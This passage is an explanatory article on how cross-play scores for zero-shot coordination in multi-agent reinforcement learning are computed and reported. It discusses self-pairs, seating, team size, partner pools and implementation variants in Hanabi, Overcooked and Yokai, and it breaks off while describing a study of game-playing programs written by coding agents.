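# Reporting cross-play results: how the choice of pairs and the selection of the best combination change the score

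## What a cross-play score measures

Cross-play tests whether artificial agents can cooperate with partners they did not train with. Researchers run a training method several times, each from a different random starting point, then have the resulting agents play a cooperative game with one another and average the scores. The test comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error, here from a reward that the whole team shares. It is meant to measure progress on *zero-shot coordination*, which is cooperation with a new partner without practice or prior agreement on how to play. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, call cross-play between runs of one method the field's primary metric.

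A *training run*, or seed, is one independent execution of a training method from its own random starting point. The *agent* is the policy that the run produces, a complete rule for choosing an action from everything the player has seen so far. An agent's *self-play score* is its joint score with the partner it trained with, often a copy of itself. The *cross-play score* is the joint score of agents from different runs, averaged over such pairs unless stated otherwise. The two scores differ mainly because of *conventions*, which are arbitrary rules of play that work only if the partner follows them too, like driving on the left.

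### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) use a game of ten levers to explain the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each pull one lever without talking. If they pull different levers, they score 0. If they pull the same lever, they score 1.0 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Self-play training lets the two players adjust to each other over many rounds. They settle on one of the nine levers that score 1.0 rather than 0.9, so every run ends with a perfect score, but which of the nine they settle on depends on chance. If one player from each of two runs is paired, their levers match with probability 1/9, and the pair scores 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.11, on average. This is barely better than the score of two players who pull levers at random (about 0.10), even though each agent does exactly what its training rewarded.

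The tenth lever gives a smaller reward than the others, but it is the only one with that reward, so two designers who have never spoken can both choose it. Their agents then earn 0.9 every time. Over 30 seeds, the self-play agents that Hu and colleagues trained earned 1.0 in training but failed when paired with each other afterwards, while agents trained with their proposed method, Other-Play, earned 0.9 in both settings. Self-play training would never choose the tenth lever, so no policy can be best on both scores in this game.

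This assumes that the levers have no useful labels. People facing a real row of levers might all choose the leftmost one. Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the designers agree on a training method but share no names for the actions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that swerve to avoid collisions. Each self-play run settles on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

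The 0.11 is an average over pairs of self-play agents, of which eight in nine score 0 and one in nine scores 1.0. The best pair in a large enough pool therefore looks perfect.

### Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai

Most published cross-play scores come from three games in which the same thing happens less visibly.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who see everyone's hand except their own. They use a limited supply of hints about colour or rank to build five stacks of cards in order. The team scores one point for each card played correctly, up to 25, and zero if it makes three wrong plays. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test bed for AI.

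That last rule varies between papers. In their games with human players, Hu and colleagues let the team keep its points after the third mistake, so Hanabi scores from different papers are not always comparable.

Overcooked is a video game about a shared kitchen. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) built a simplified version for research, described in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks fill pots with onions, dish out the soup and serve as many soups as they can in limited time. Both get the same reward for each soup. In the version that *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes, two cooks who step towards the same square both stay where they are. Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, added harder kitchens where each cook sees only part of the kitchen and scores can fall below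 zero.

In Yokai, players gather face-down cards into clusters of one colour. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint card. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto et al., 2025) turns the game into a benchmark. Most of the achievable score comes from taking the risk of ending the game early, before anyone has seen every card.

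Conventions in these games can be strange. Hu and colleagues found a Hanabi agent that hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Either convention works well with the agent's own training partner. Bard and colleagues had already seen the effect of such mismatches in 2019, when teams of agents from separate runs scored only slightly more than zero.

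### The cross-play matrix

Write J(a, b) for the average score over many games when agent a takes the first role and agent b the second. The order matters because roles differ: someone moves first in Hanabi, and the two cooks in an OvercookedV2 kitchen may have different jobs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, therefore define the cross-play score of a pair as the average over both ways of seating it:

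XP(a, b) = ½ [ J(a, b) + J(b, a) ]

With S runs there are S × S ways to fill the two roles. Their scores form the *cross-play matrix*, with the agent in the first role down the side and the agent in the second role along the top, and self-play lies on the diagonal. Three summary numbers follow:

mean self-play = (1 / S) × the sum of J(i, i) over all runs i

mean cross-play = 1 / (S(S − 1)) × the sum of J(i, j) over all i ≠ j

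gap = mean self-play − mean cross-play

The second of these is the *all-pairs average*. Here is an invented matrix for three runs, with scores on Hanabi's scale:

| First role | with A | with B | with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| B | 14 | 23 | 4 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 25 |

The diagonal averages (24 + 23 + 25) / 3 = 24. The other six cells average 72 / 6 = 12, so the gap is 12 points. Averaged over roles, the pair A–B scores 12, A–C scores 21 and B–C scores 3.

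For games with more than two players, *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer et al., 2025) gives each seat to an agent from a different run and averages the scores over all seatings.

### What the average estimates

Nobody cares about runs A, B and C as such. They stand in for the method, and the next person to use the method will get other runs. Treutlein and colleagues make this precise by treating a learning algorithm as something that takes in a game and returns a probability distribution over policies. A training run is one draw from that distribution. Forkel and colleagues then state the target for a method L, which for two players reads:

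μ = E[ XP(π₁, π₂) ], where π₁ and π₂ are independent draws from L

μ is the expected joint score of two agents produced by two parties who each run the method once, independently. The all-pairs average is an unbiased estimate of μ, provided that runs are included in the matrix regardless of their scores. Its precision is harder to estimate because each agent appears in many cells.

A cross-play score depends on chance in both the cards dealt and the runs that produced the agents. Forkel and colleagues can play 5,000 games of Hanabi in about a quarter of a second, but a single two-player run of one of their methods took more than 40 hours. A score can therefore average over many thousands of games and still reflect only a handful of runs of the method.

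How much the distribution matters is easiest to see in another game from Treutlein and colleagues. There are two levers and two rounds. In each round the players earn 1 if they match and −1 if they do not, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. Agents trained with Other-Play pull at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan works as long as both follow it. (If they fail to match, they pull at random again.) Two agents with the same plan can expect 0.5 points over the game; a repeater and a switcher can expect −0.5. If a fraction p of runs learns to repeat and the rest learn to switch, the expected cross-play score works out at

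μ = ½ (2p − 1)²

which is 0.5 when all runs agree, 0.32 when nine in ten do, and zero when they split evenly. The self-play score is 0.5 in every case. Treutlein and colleagues found both plans among their trained agents, so this was a real failure of Other-Play and not just a possibility on paper.

Several other numbers from the same matrix are easy to mistake for μ. One is a particular agent's score, averaged over its possible partners. In the invented matrix, this is 16.5 for A, 12 for C and 7.5 for B, although C has the highest self-play score. Someone who intends to release agent A would want its figure, but it is little help in predicting how a new run would perform. Another is the score of a particular pair, such as the 3 points of B and C. The *best-pair score*, here 21, is the highest score among all tested pairs of different agents. Unlike μ, it depends on the number of pairs tested.

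μ is also limited because both agents come from the same method. An agent that always pulls the 0.9 lever scores 0.9 with others like it and zero with any self-play agent. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an outsider paired with self-play agents can do no better than pick among the nine good levers at random, which scores 0.11 on average. Chirra and colleagues therefore treat a high score in cross-play between runs of one method (*inter-seed cross-play*) as necessary for zero-shot coordination but not sufficient.

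### Why self-play scores belong beside cross-play scores

Three training methods recur in the literature on cross-play. Other-Play trains an agent with a partner whose view of the game is randomly relabelled, for example by swapping card colours in Hanabi, so that rules tied to arbitrary labels stop working. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains an agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, which prevents private codes from forming. Entropy regularisation rewards an agent during training for keeping its choice of actions random, which discourages it from committing to one of several equally good conventions.

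The table compares self-play with cross-play for a few methods. Independent PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning baseline, and Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a varied population of partners. The OvercookedV2 rows are for the Demo Cook Simple kitchen, and the Yokai rows are for the two-player game with nine cards and perfect memory.

| Game | Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Source |
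|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, two players | Independent PPO, weak entropy bonus | 24.51 | 15.45 | Forkel and colleagues |
| Hanabi, two players | Independent PPO, stronger entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.45 | Forkel and colleagues |
| OvercookedV2 | Self-play training | 172 | 36 | *OvercookedV2* |
| OvercookedV2 | Fictitious Co-Play | 22 | 1 | Chirra and colleagues |
| Yokai | Independent PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | Chirra and colleagues |
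| Yokai | Policies that GPT-6 Astra wrote as code | 7.5 | 7.3 | Chirra and colleagues |

The two Hanabi rows differ by 0.03 points in self-play and by nine points in cross-play. Anyone who looked only at self-play would call the two versions equal or slightly prefer the worse one. The version with the weak bonus did even worse in cross-play with five players, where Forkel and colleagues measured 24.09 in self-play and 0.32 in cross-play. The Yokai rows show the same pattern between two very different methods, one that trains a neural network and one that has a language model write a program.

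A low cross-play score alone does not show what went wrong. Suppose a method produced agents that pulled one of the nine good levers at random in every game. Their cross-play score would be 0.11, the same as for self-play training, but so would their self-play score. These agents have no conventions, so clashing conventions cannot explain their low score. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores is 0.89 for self-play training and zero for the random agents, so it distinguishes the two cases.

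But the gap is a poor way to rank methods. Fictitious Co-Play has a gap of 21 points in the table, against 136 for self-play training, yet its agents do worse with strangers than self-play agents do. Its gap is small because its agents also play badly with themselves. In a harder version of Yokai, where players must remember the cards they have seen, Chirra and colleagues list Other-Play at 0.0 in both self-play and cross-play, so the gap is zero even though the agents score nothing. Forkel and colleagues found the same problem when they increased the entropy bonus in Yokai. The gap closed only once the bonus was so strong that the agents could no longer learn to play.

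## Which pairs count when all agents come from one method

Self-play scores belong beside the cross-play score, but they should stay out of the average. The *self-pairs* on the diagonal of a matrix for S runs carry a weight of 1/S in an average over all its cells:

whole-matrix average = mean cross-play + gap / S

Forkel and colleagues ran PPO with the weak entropy bonus four times in two-player Hanabi, so four of the sixteen cells in the matrix are self-pairs. These average 24.51, and including them would raise the overall average from 15.45 to (24.51 + 3 × 15.45) / 4, or about 17.7.

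For the same gap, the error would fall to 0.9 points with ten runs and 0.3 with thirty. The error grows with the gap, so it adds most to the scores of methods that depend most on their own partners. It adds less than 0.01 points to the score of the version with the stronger entropy bonus, whose lead over the weak version shrinks from 9.0 points to 6.7.

Self-pairs can even reverse a ranking. Forkel and colleagues also varied a setting that controls how far an agent's learning relies on its own forecasts of the score. One combination of settings gave 14.96 in both self-play and cross-play. Another gave 24.41 in self-play and 14.36 in cross-play, so it is 0.6 points behind with strangers. Over the whole matrix it averages 16.9 and comes out 1.9 points ahead. (Its cross-play scores varied so much between pairs that four runs cannot settle which combination is really better.)

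A pair of different runs that happen to share a convention stays in the average, because two independent designers could also match by luck. In the lever game, one pair in nine chooses the same lever this way. The average must exclude self-pairs because their players trained together. For the same reason, two saved copies of one run from different points in its training do not count as two runs.

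### Both seatings

A small game in *Off-Belief Learning* shows how much it can matter which agent in a pair takes which role, because the two roles have almost nothing in common. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. She can signal with a light bulb, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too, or end the game for 1 point. Bob then either guesses the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and gets 0.5 points.

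Suppose run A produces an agent that trusts only what it can see. As Alice it removes the barrier, and as Bob it ignores the light and bails out. Run B produces an agent that uses a light code, but as Bob it also guesses correctly whenever it sees the pet. With Alice from A and Bob from B, the team loses 5 points for removing the barrier and gains 10 for the correct guess, so it ends with 5. With Alice from B and Bob from A, it ends with 0.5. The pair's cross-play score is the average, 2.75, so testing only one seating would give a score 2.25 points too high or too low.

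The average for a whole method is less sensitive to seating than the score of a single pair. If runs fill the roles at random, both seatings have the same expected score because both agents are drawn from the same distribution, so testing both only reduces noise. In the invented matrix of runs A, B and C, the three cells above the diagonal average 12, as do the three below it, even though A and B score 10 in one seating and 14 in the other.

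Seating matters more for a claim about a particular pair, or for a comparison between groups of agents. If the agents with larger networks always move first, nobody can separate the effect of network size from the effect of moving first. Playing games takes little compute compared with training, so skipping half the seatings is rarely justified. Hu and colleagues played 10,000 games for every cell of their Hanabi matrices, with the first mover on one axis and the second on the other. But the number of seatings grows quickly with team size, from 6 for three players to 24 for four and 120 for five.

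### Teams of three or more

With three players, a cross-play team can be two copies of one agent and one copy of another, or three agents from three runs. *Off-Belief Learning* reports that the game is harder for three different agents, and it gives three-player cross-play scores only for those teams.

If two players in a three-player team are copies of one agent, one of the team's three pairs shares all its conventions, and hints between those two work as they did in training. If all three players come from different runs, no pair has that advantage. For example, suppose all three players in the lever game must pull the same lever to score. A team with two copies of one self-play agent and one agent from another run would score one time in nine, while a team of three agents from separate runs would score one time in 81.

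Hanabi is less strict than that, since a team can misread some hints and still score. But cross-play scores can collapse as the team grows. In the table below, every player in a cross-play team comes from a different run. The PPO rows are from Forkel and colleagues, and the last two rows are from *Off-Belief Learning*. Level 4 means four rounds of off-belief learning, each using the previous round's agent as its reference policy.

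| Method in Hanabi | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, weak entropy bonus, self-play | 24.51 | 24.76 | 24.59 | 24.09 |
| PPO, weak entropy bonus, cross-play | 15.45 | 3.57 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| PPO, stronger entropy bonus, cross-play | 24.45 | 24.28 | 24.10 | 21.27 |
| Other-Play, cross-play | 21.77 | 17.36 | – | – |
| Off-belief learning, level 4, cross-play | 23.76 | 23.02 | – | – |

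Self-play scores barely change as teams grow, so larger teams are not much harder for partners who trained together. Among agents that did not train together, Other-Play loses 4.4 points when teams grow from two players to three, while off-belief learning loses only 0.7. If each three-player team included two copies of one agent, some of that difference would probably disappear, and Other-Play would look closer to off-belief learning than it is.

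In the right-hand columns, the four-player scores come from four runs per method and the five-player scores from five. When every player must come from a different run, each method has only one possible team at each of these sizes. So 0.31 is one team's average over its 24 seatings, and 0.32 is one team's average over 120 seatings. For comparison, the ten runs behind each three-player score in *Off-Belief Learning* can form 120 different teams, not counting changes in seating.

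A team of three different agents is the right test if three parties will each train their own. If one company will field two copies of its agent with another party's agent, a team with that composition is a better test, and its score should be reported separately. *Off-Belief Learning* uses such mixed teams with a bot trained on human games, and averages over teams with one bot and teams with two.

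### Different networks and the two SAD scores

The runs discussed so far differ only by chance. Researchers can also vary the network or the training settings between runs of the same method, which changes what the cross-play score measures.

The best-known case is Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a self-play method for Hanabi. During training, SAD agents see both the move their partner makes and the move it rated best, which can differ because training includes random exploration. Hu and colleagues trained twelve SAD agents, using four network designs with three seeds each. The networks had one or two layers before their memory layers, and some had a shortcut around the memory layers. Of the 66 possible pairs of agents, 54 combine different designs. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

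Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, report 4.5 for the same method. Their pool contained the same 12 agents plus 13 more from the original release of SAD, and they also left out self-pairs. The two papers' figures for SAD differ by a factor of nearly two.

The added agents must account for nearly all of the change. Lucas and Allen also tested two pools from Hu and colleagues that they did not enlarge: SAD with Other-Play, and SAD with both Other-Play and a side task of predicting which cards are playable. These pools scored 15.3 and 22.1, compared with 15.32 and 22.07 originally. A difference in how the games were scored would have changed these figures too.

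The two averages are not enough to establish whether SAD agents cooperate better when their networks are alike, even though the 13 added agents apparently differ only in seed and so made the pool less varied. A pool of 25 agents has 600 cells off the diagonal. The twelve older agents account for 132 of them, at an average of 2.52, so the other 468 must average about 5.1. Of these, 156 pair two added agents and 312 pair an added agent with one of the twelve. The published average would be the same whether the 156 cells average about 10 and the 312 about 2.5, which would fit the idea that similar networks help, or both groups average about 5, which would not.

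Even if the first possibility were true, other explanations would remain open. Hu and colleagues generated training data twice as fast as the original SAD work had, so the two sets of agents differ in more than their networks. The same increase in the number of agents also barely changed the score of SAD with the side task alone, which was 17.65 with twelve agents and 17.7 with 25. If uniform networks reliably raised cross-play scores, this score should have risen noticeably too.

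Chance alone could also explain the two-point difference between the SAD pools. Forkel and colleagues report two sets of four runs of PPO with the weak entropy bonus, apparently with identical settings. One set scored 15.45 in cross-play and the other 22.78. The comparison is loose because the SAD pools are larger and share twelve agents.

For their games with people, Hu and colleagues used a self-play agent from the original release that scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed. They had picked this agent for its cross-play score, and the release included several training methods, so its score is no guide to how a typical SAD agent performs. The gap between 20.99 and 2.52 is therefore weaker evidence for the effect of similar networks than it looks.

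SAD does badly with unfamiliar partners whichever pairs are counted, since 2.52 and 4.5 are both far below its 24 in self-play. A finer comparison with another method would need pools of the same make-up. *Off-Belief Learning* prints the 2.52 next to scores from five runs of a single network design, with a warning that the numbers are not directly comparable.

There is better evidence that network design matters for Other-Play. In Hu and colleagues' matrix for SAD with Other-Play, agents with the simplest network cooperate almost perfectly with each other, although the whole pool averages only 15.32. As the networks become more complicated, different strategies appear and scores fall. Scores may fall because agents with different networks cooperate poorly. Complicated networks may also allow more odd conventions, in which case two agents with the same complicated design would cooperate poorly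 too.

Averaging the matrix in blocks helps separate such explanations. Forkel and colleagues did this for the strength of the entropy bonus in two-player Hanabi. They trained 40 agents for each of several network designs, four at each of ten strengths, and averaged the scores for every combination of strengths. Agents trained with different strengths cooperated almost perfectly if both bonuses were strong and close to each other. Networks without memory needed a much stronger bonus for this than networks with memory. So whether a small difference in settings lowers the score can depend on where in the range the settings lie.

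### Twenty-two versions of Other-Play

Two designers who agree on a method normally each write their own code. The ideal test would have several independent teams implement the method from its description and then pair their agents, but that is expensive, so nearly all published work uses one implementation with different seeds. Wolski and colleagues tried to find out how much this shortcut misses.

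They chose Other-Play in Yokai, with independent PPO as the underlying learning algorithm. They began with three kinds of network, two with memory (GRU and LSTM) and one without, and two strengths of entropy bonus. To get further versions they changed details that a written description of a method often leaves open, such as:

- how the network's weights start out
- whether the learning rate falls during training
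- how many hidden layers the network has
- how strictly the algorithm limits the size of each update
- how much it discounts later rewards

This gave 22 implementations. Training each one eight times produced 176 agents. A single run took up to nine hours on a graphics processor, so the whole experiment may have needed around 1,600 hours.

They then discarded every implementation whose average self-play score was below 5. This removed 11 of the 22, including all the networks without memory. The remaining 11 implementations had 88 agents in total.

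Pairs of agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 in cross-play, and pairs from different implementations averaged 4.85. The difference of 0.04 is small compared with the 95% interval for the first figure, which runs from 4.61 to 5.17. Wolski and colleagues conclude that cross-play between seeds is a reasonable substitute for cross-play between implementations.

For the implementations that passed the filter, this seems right, at least to within a few tenths of a point. The result is also useful because nobody had previously checked systematically whether changing details like these would make Other-Play agents learn incompatible conventions, and it was quite possible that it would.

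But the two figures can be close even when the agents cooperate poorly. In the lever game, self-play agents would average 0.11 in cross-play whether or not they came from the same implementation, because different code would cause no more failures than different seeds already do. In Yokai, every implementation that passed the filter averaged at least 5 in self-play, so some gap between self-play and cross-play remains there too.

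The filter is harder to evaluate. Wolski and colleagues wanted to measure clashes between competent agents, which incompetent agents would have obscured. Suppose, for illustration, that good implementations score 5, bad ones score 2, and a mixed pair does only as well as its worse member. With 11 of each, pairs from the same implementation would average 3.5 and pairs from different implementations about 2.7. That gap would look like a failure to coordinate across implementations, but it would arise because half the agents play badly with everyone. The filter prevents this confusion. A real designer could also apply it, because checking an agent's self-play score doesn't require anyone else's agents.

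Still, the filter narrows the claim considerably. The 22 implementations form 231 pairs, and the score of 4.85 covers 55 of them, about a quarter. Someone who implements Other-Play from a description could easily end up with an agent like those in the discarded half. The result applies to them only if they notice the poor self-play score and fix the agent. Otherwise, the agent will presumably play badly with its partners, which the 4.85 doesn't reflect. So the study supports the claim that competent implementations are compatible, but it doesn't show that Other-Play is robust to implementation details in the everyday sense, since some of those details decided whether the agents could play at all.

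The filter also kept or removed whole implementations, which left some weak agents in the pool. In one implementation that passed, three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest. At least one of those three appears in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, so a few weak runs can affect most pairs even when most runs are sound.

One team wrote all 22 implementations, starting from a handful of base versions and changing details of each. Independent teams would share less code and would probably differ in many details at once. They might even disagree about the method itself, because Other-Play needs a list of the relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and two teams with different lists would be training for different goals.

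Wolski and colleagues say that the result covers one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method, and that off-belief learning and algorithms such as Q-learning remain untested. Results from Hanabi are some reason to be cautious about extending it, because a filter on self-play scores there would have passed PPO with the weak entropy bonus as readily as PPO with the stronger one, even though their two-player cross-play scores differ by nine points.

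## Partners from other methods, other models and people

All 88 agents behind the Yokai result came from a single method. In use, an agent may meet people or agents that someone else trained in another way. *Inter-method cross-play* pairs agents from different training methods. Lucas and Allen formally defined it in 2022, although the Hanabi competitions of 2018 and 2019 had already tried the idea. The best entry scored 20.6 in the track for teams of identical agents and 13.2 in the track for mixed teams.

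A method's score now depends on a pool of other methods:

inter-method score of A = average of XP(a, b), with a from method A and b from any other method in the pool

The *one-sided* score takes b only from methods not designed for play with strangers. Lucas and Allen added it because methods designed for this might play well with one another, which would give them an unfair advantage in a pool full of such methods.

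Lucas and Allen tested 128 agents from nine methods in two-player Hanabi. Other researchers had trained 104 of them, and the remaining 24 came from two versions of Lucas and Allen's own method, Any-Play. In Any-Play, one player receives a random number at the start of each training game, and both players earn a bonus if the second player can work out the number from the first player's moves. The guesser therefore practices with many styles of play, and only guessers take part in the tests. Each pairing played 2,500 games, about 41 million in total.

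The one-sided pool consists of SAD and two older self-play methods, IQL and VDN. Each IQL agent learns the value of each action on its own, while VDN agents learn values that add up to a team value. In the table, "side task" means predicting which cards are playable.

| Method | Agents | With own method | With other methods | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 12 | 11.9 | 11.1 | – |
| VDN | 13 | 8.1 | 9.2 | – |
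| SAD | 25 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD, side task | 25 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD, Other-Play | 12 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD, Other-Play, side task | 12 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning | 5 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD, Any-Play | 12 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD, Any-Play, side task | 12 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Of the nine methods, off-belief learning scores highest when its agents are paired with each other and lowest when they are paired with agents from the other methods. Lucas and Allen think this is because its runs all arrive at the same policy. Nothing steers agents trained by other methods toward that policy, and off-belief training does not prepare an agent for partners who play differently.

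Across nine methods, Lucas and Allen report a correlation of only 0.24 between the score with partners trained by the same method (inter-seed cross-play) and the score with partners trained by other methods. Off-belief learning accounts for nearly all of the mismatch. Without it, the correlation over the remaining eight methods is about 0.95. Those eight are closely related, and most are variants of SAD, so inter-seed scores may predict performance with unfamiliar partners well within a family of methods but poorly for a method that works on a different principle.

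Agents sometimes score higher with partners from other methods than with partners from their own method, as VDN and SAD agents both do.

### How the pool shapes the score

Lucas and Allen warn that inter-method scores from different pools cannot be compared, and that someone could compose a pool to favour a particular method. In their own results, for example, the 5.2 for off-belief learning is an average over 123 partners. The 50 partners in the one-sided pool average 1.0, so if every partner counts equally, the other 73 must average about 8.1. Changing the proportions of the two groups could move the score anywhere between 1 and 8 without any agent playing differently.

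The choice of pool can also reverse a ranking. SAD with Other-Play scores higher than SAD with Any-Play over the whole pool (12.2 vs. 10.3) but lower in the one-sided test (5.8 vs. 6.4).

How closely a method is related to its partners also matters. Half of the one-sided pool consists of SAD agents, and every method with a one-sided score except off-belief learning builds on SAD. Lucas and Allen concluded that this probably did not help Any-Play, since SAD itself does worse across methods than IQL or VDN. That is a fair point about SAD as a starting point for Any-Play, but it doesn't settle whether off-belief learning is at a disadvantage because it doesn't build on SAD.

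An agent's inter-method score seems to depend heavily on how many agents in the pool happen to play like the partners it trained with. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained ten agents with each of three methods, IQL, VDN and SAD, and tested all 900 pairings. For each pairing, they also estimated how often the new partner would choose the same move as the agent's training partner in the same situation. This similarity correlated with the score at 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the method. The 900 pairings include 30 in which an agent plays with itself, which probably raises the correlation a little.

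Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, computed one-sided scores with a different pool of partners, 40 agents from four methods. The pool included SAD with the side task, which Lucas and Allen had treated as a method under test. Off-belief learning scored 3.80, compared with 1.0 in Lucas and Allen's results, and Other-Play scored 13.48, compared with 5.8 and 5.6 for the two versions they tested. The tested agents also differed, so the pool may not explain the whole difference. But Hui and colleagues found that some of the 40 partners were easy for every method to play with and others were hard for every method, so adding a few easy partners would raise every method's score.

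Off-belief learning came last in both one-sided tests, so its weakness with self-play agents seems real. The exact size of that weakness depends on the pool of agents.

### Should partners share a method?

Researchers disagree about whether a low inter-method score counts against a method. Lucas and Allen argue that it does, because nobody can guarantee that an agent's real-world partners will share its algorithm. For example, two companies whose robots meet on a pavement may never have discussed training methods. Lucas and Allen also cite an experiment in which Siu and colleagues had people play Hanabi with an agent that had a top inter-seed score. The players reacted badly to it and strongly preferred another agent that was not optimised for that score.

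The case for inter-seed cross-play starts from a different idea of what a method is for. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game between parties who each receive the same task with its labels shuffled. Each party trains a whole team with a learning algorithm and keeps one member, and these members then play together. The problem is to find one algorithm to recommend to everyone:

choose the algorithm σ that maximises U(σ, σ), the expected joint score when both parties use σ

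Apart from the shuffled labels, this is the quantity μ that inter-seed cross-play estimates. On this view, a training method is a proposal for a common standard, and a standard should be judged by what happens when everyone adopts it. A rule to drive on the left works badly among people who drive on the right, but that isn't a reason not to have a rule.

The lever game shows a problem with the one-sided score. When paired with a pool of self-play agents, a method that picks among the nine good levers at random scores 0.11, while one that always pulls the 0.9 lever scores zero. But if everyone adopted the random method, they would score only 0.11 with each other, compared with 0.9 if everyone pulled the 0.9 lever. Researchers who optimised one-sided scores could end up with agents that adapt to bad conventions and never replace them.

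*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the same goal in similar terms. The parties agree on a learning rule and implement it separately, without agreeing on random seeds. The goal is to play well with other rational partners who start from the same minimal assumptions, without using any data about how particular groups behave.

However, Treutlein and colleagues found a problem with their own formalism. They proved that its best solution is a version of Other-Play with a tie-breaking rule. In their experiments, each party trains up to 32 policies and feeds records of the policies' games into a neural network with random weights. Each party then keeps the policy with the highest average network output. This works because the parties have agreed on the seed for the weights and so share the same arbitrary network, but zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without arbitrary agreements.

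They therefore propose that the parties share only high-level ideas, not seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they leave the formal definition to others.

This also weakens the case for the usual test. When all runs use the same code, a high inter-seed score can come from a sound general principle or from an arbitrary feature of the code. Wolski and colleagues addressed this for Other-Play in Yokai by pairing 11 implementations with one another, but few other methods have had such a test.

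Inter-seed cross-play is a good way to judge a proposed standard, but it is much weaker evidence about partners who never adopted that standard. Papers often switch between these two uses. Wolski and colleagues begin with agents that must cooperate with people and with other agents whose training may be unknown, but then assume that all parties agreed on the algorithm. A few engineering teams could plausibly agree on a method, but it is implausible that people would, and they are the intended partners in much of this research.

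### Building a pool on purpose

Most pools consist of whatever agents are available from earlier papers. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains partners specifically for testing, partly because ordinary pools can overlap with the partners used in training. Fictitious Co-Play, for example, trains an agent with a population of self-play agents. Self-play populations from different seeds behave much alike, so testing that agent with new self-play agents is close to testing it on its training data.

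The procedure has six steps:

1. The researchers list events that can happen in the game, such as a cook picking up an onion.
2. They draw random weights for a few of these events and add the weighted events to the normal reward. A partner with this reward might like handling plates, for instance, but it still wants the team to serve soup.
3. They train this partner together with a second agent that receives only the normal reward. The second agent learns to play as well as it can with this partner, so it approximates the partner's *best response*.
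4. After repeating this many times, they choose a set of partners whose best responses differ as much as possible.
5. They add earlier saved copies of the chosen partners, which are about half as good, so that the set also includes weaker players.
6. They let the agent under test play with each partner and divide its score by the score of that partner's best response.

Step 4 needs a measure of difference. Wang and colleagues count how often each event occurs when best response i plays, which gives a list of numbers θᵢ. They then compute

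Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ and diversity = det K

The determinant is 0 for two best responses with counts (1, 0) and (1, 0), and 1 for two with counts (1, 0) and (0, 1). The comparison uses best responses because two partners can behave quite differently and still require the same behaviour from a teammate, in which case the pair would add little to the test.

The division in step 6 can change a ranking. Suppose the best response scores 200 with a strong partner and 40 with a weak one. With the same partners, agent X scores 100 and 36, and agent Y scores 130 and 10. Y has the higher average score, 70 against 68. But X reaches 50% and 90% of the best response's scores, an average of 0.70, while Y reaches 65% and 25%, an average of 0.45. Plain averages are dominated by partners with whom high scores are possible.

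Wang and colleagues combine the ratios by averaging the middle half. This makes the result more stable but discards the worst quarter, so an agent that fails completely with one partner in five can get the same score as one that does tolerably with all of them. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting the range of the middle half, but this leaves out the same failures.

They checked the procedure against people in two Overcooked kitchens, using agents from five methods. The procedure's ranking of the methods had a rank correlation with the human results of 0.90 in one kitchen and 1.00 in the other. The correlations were 0.90 and 0.60 when the partners were trained to imitate people, and 0.70 and 0.10 when they were self-play agents. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because with five methods, swapping two neighbours in a ranking that matches perfectly lowers the correlation by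 0.1. All the rankings also put self-play training last, so part of the agreement was easy to get.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to design the list of events by hand and that it may not represent the partners an agent will meet. Chirra and colleagues object more generally that a varied set of unseen partners need not resemble likely partners in the real world. A designed pool is still easier to criticise than a pool of leftover agents, because its assumptions are written down.

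### Programs written by language models

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues studied a newer source of agents, programs written by *coding agents*, which are language models with tools for editing files and running code. They asked each coding agent to write a program that plays a cooperative game well with partners written independently. The coding agent had two hours to revise its program and could test it only by having it play with copies of itself. It had no access to the internet or the game's source code. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

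Each model was run six times. Each run started in a fresh workspace, without access to the other runs' output, and used a differently worded prompt with the same content. If the wording had been identical, the six programs might have agreed only for that reason.

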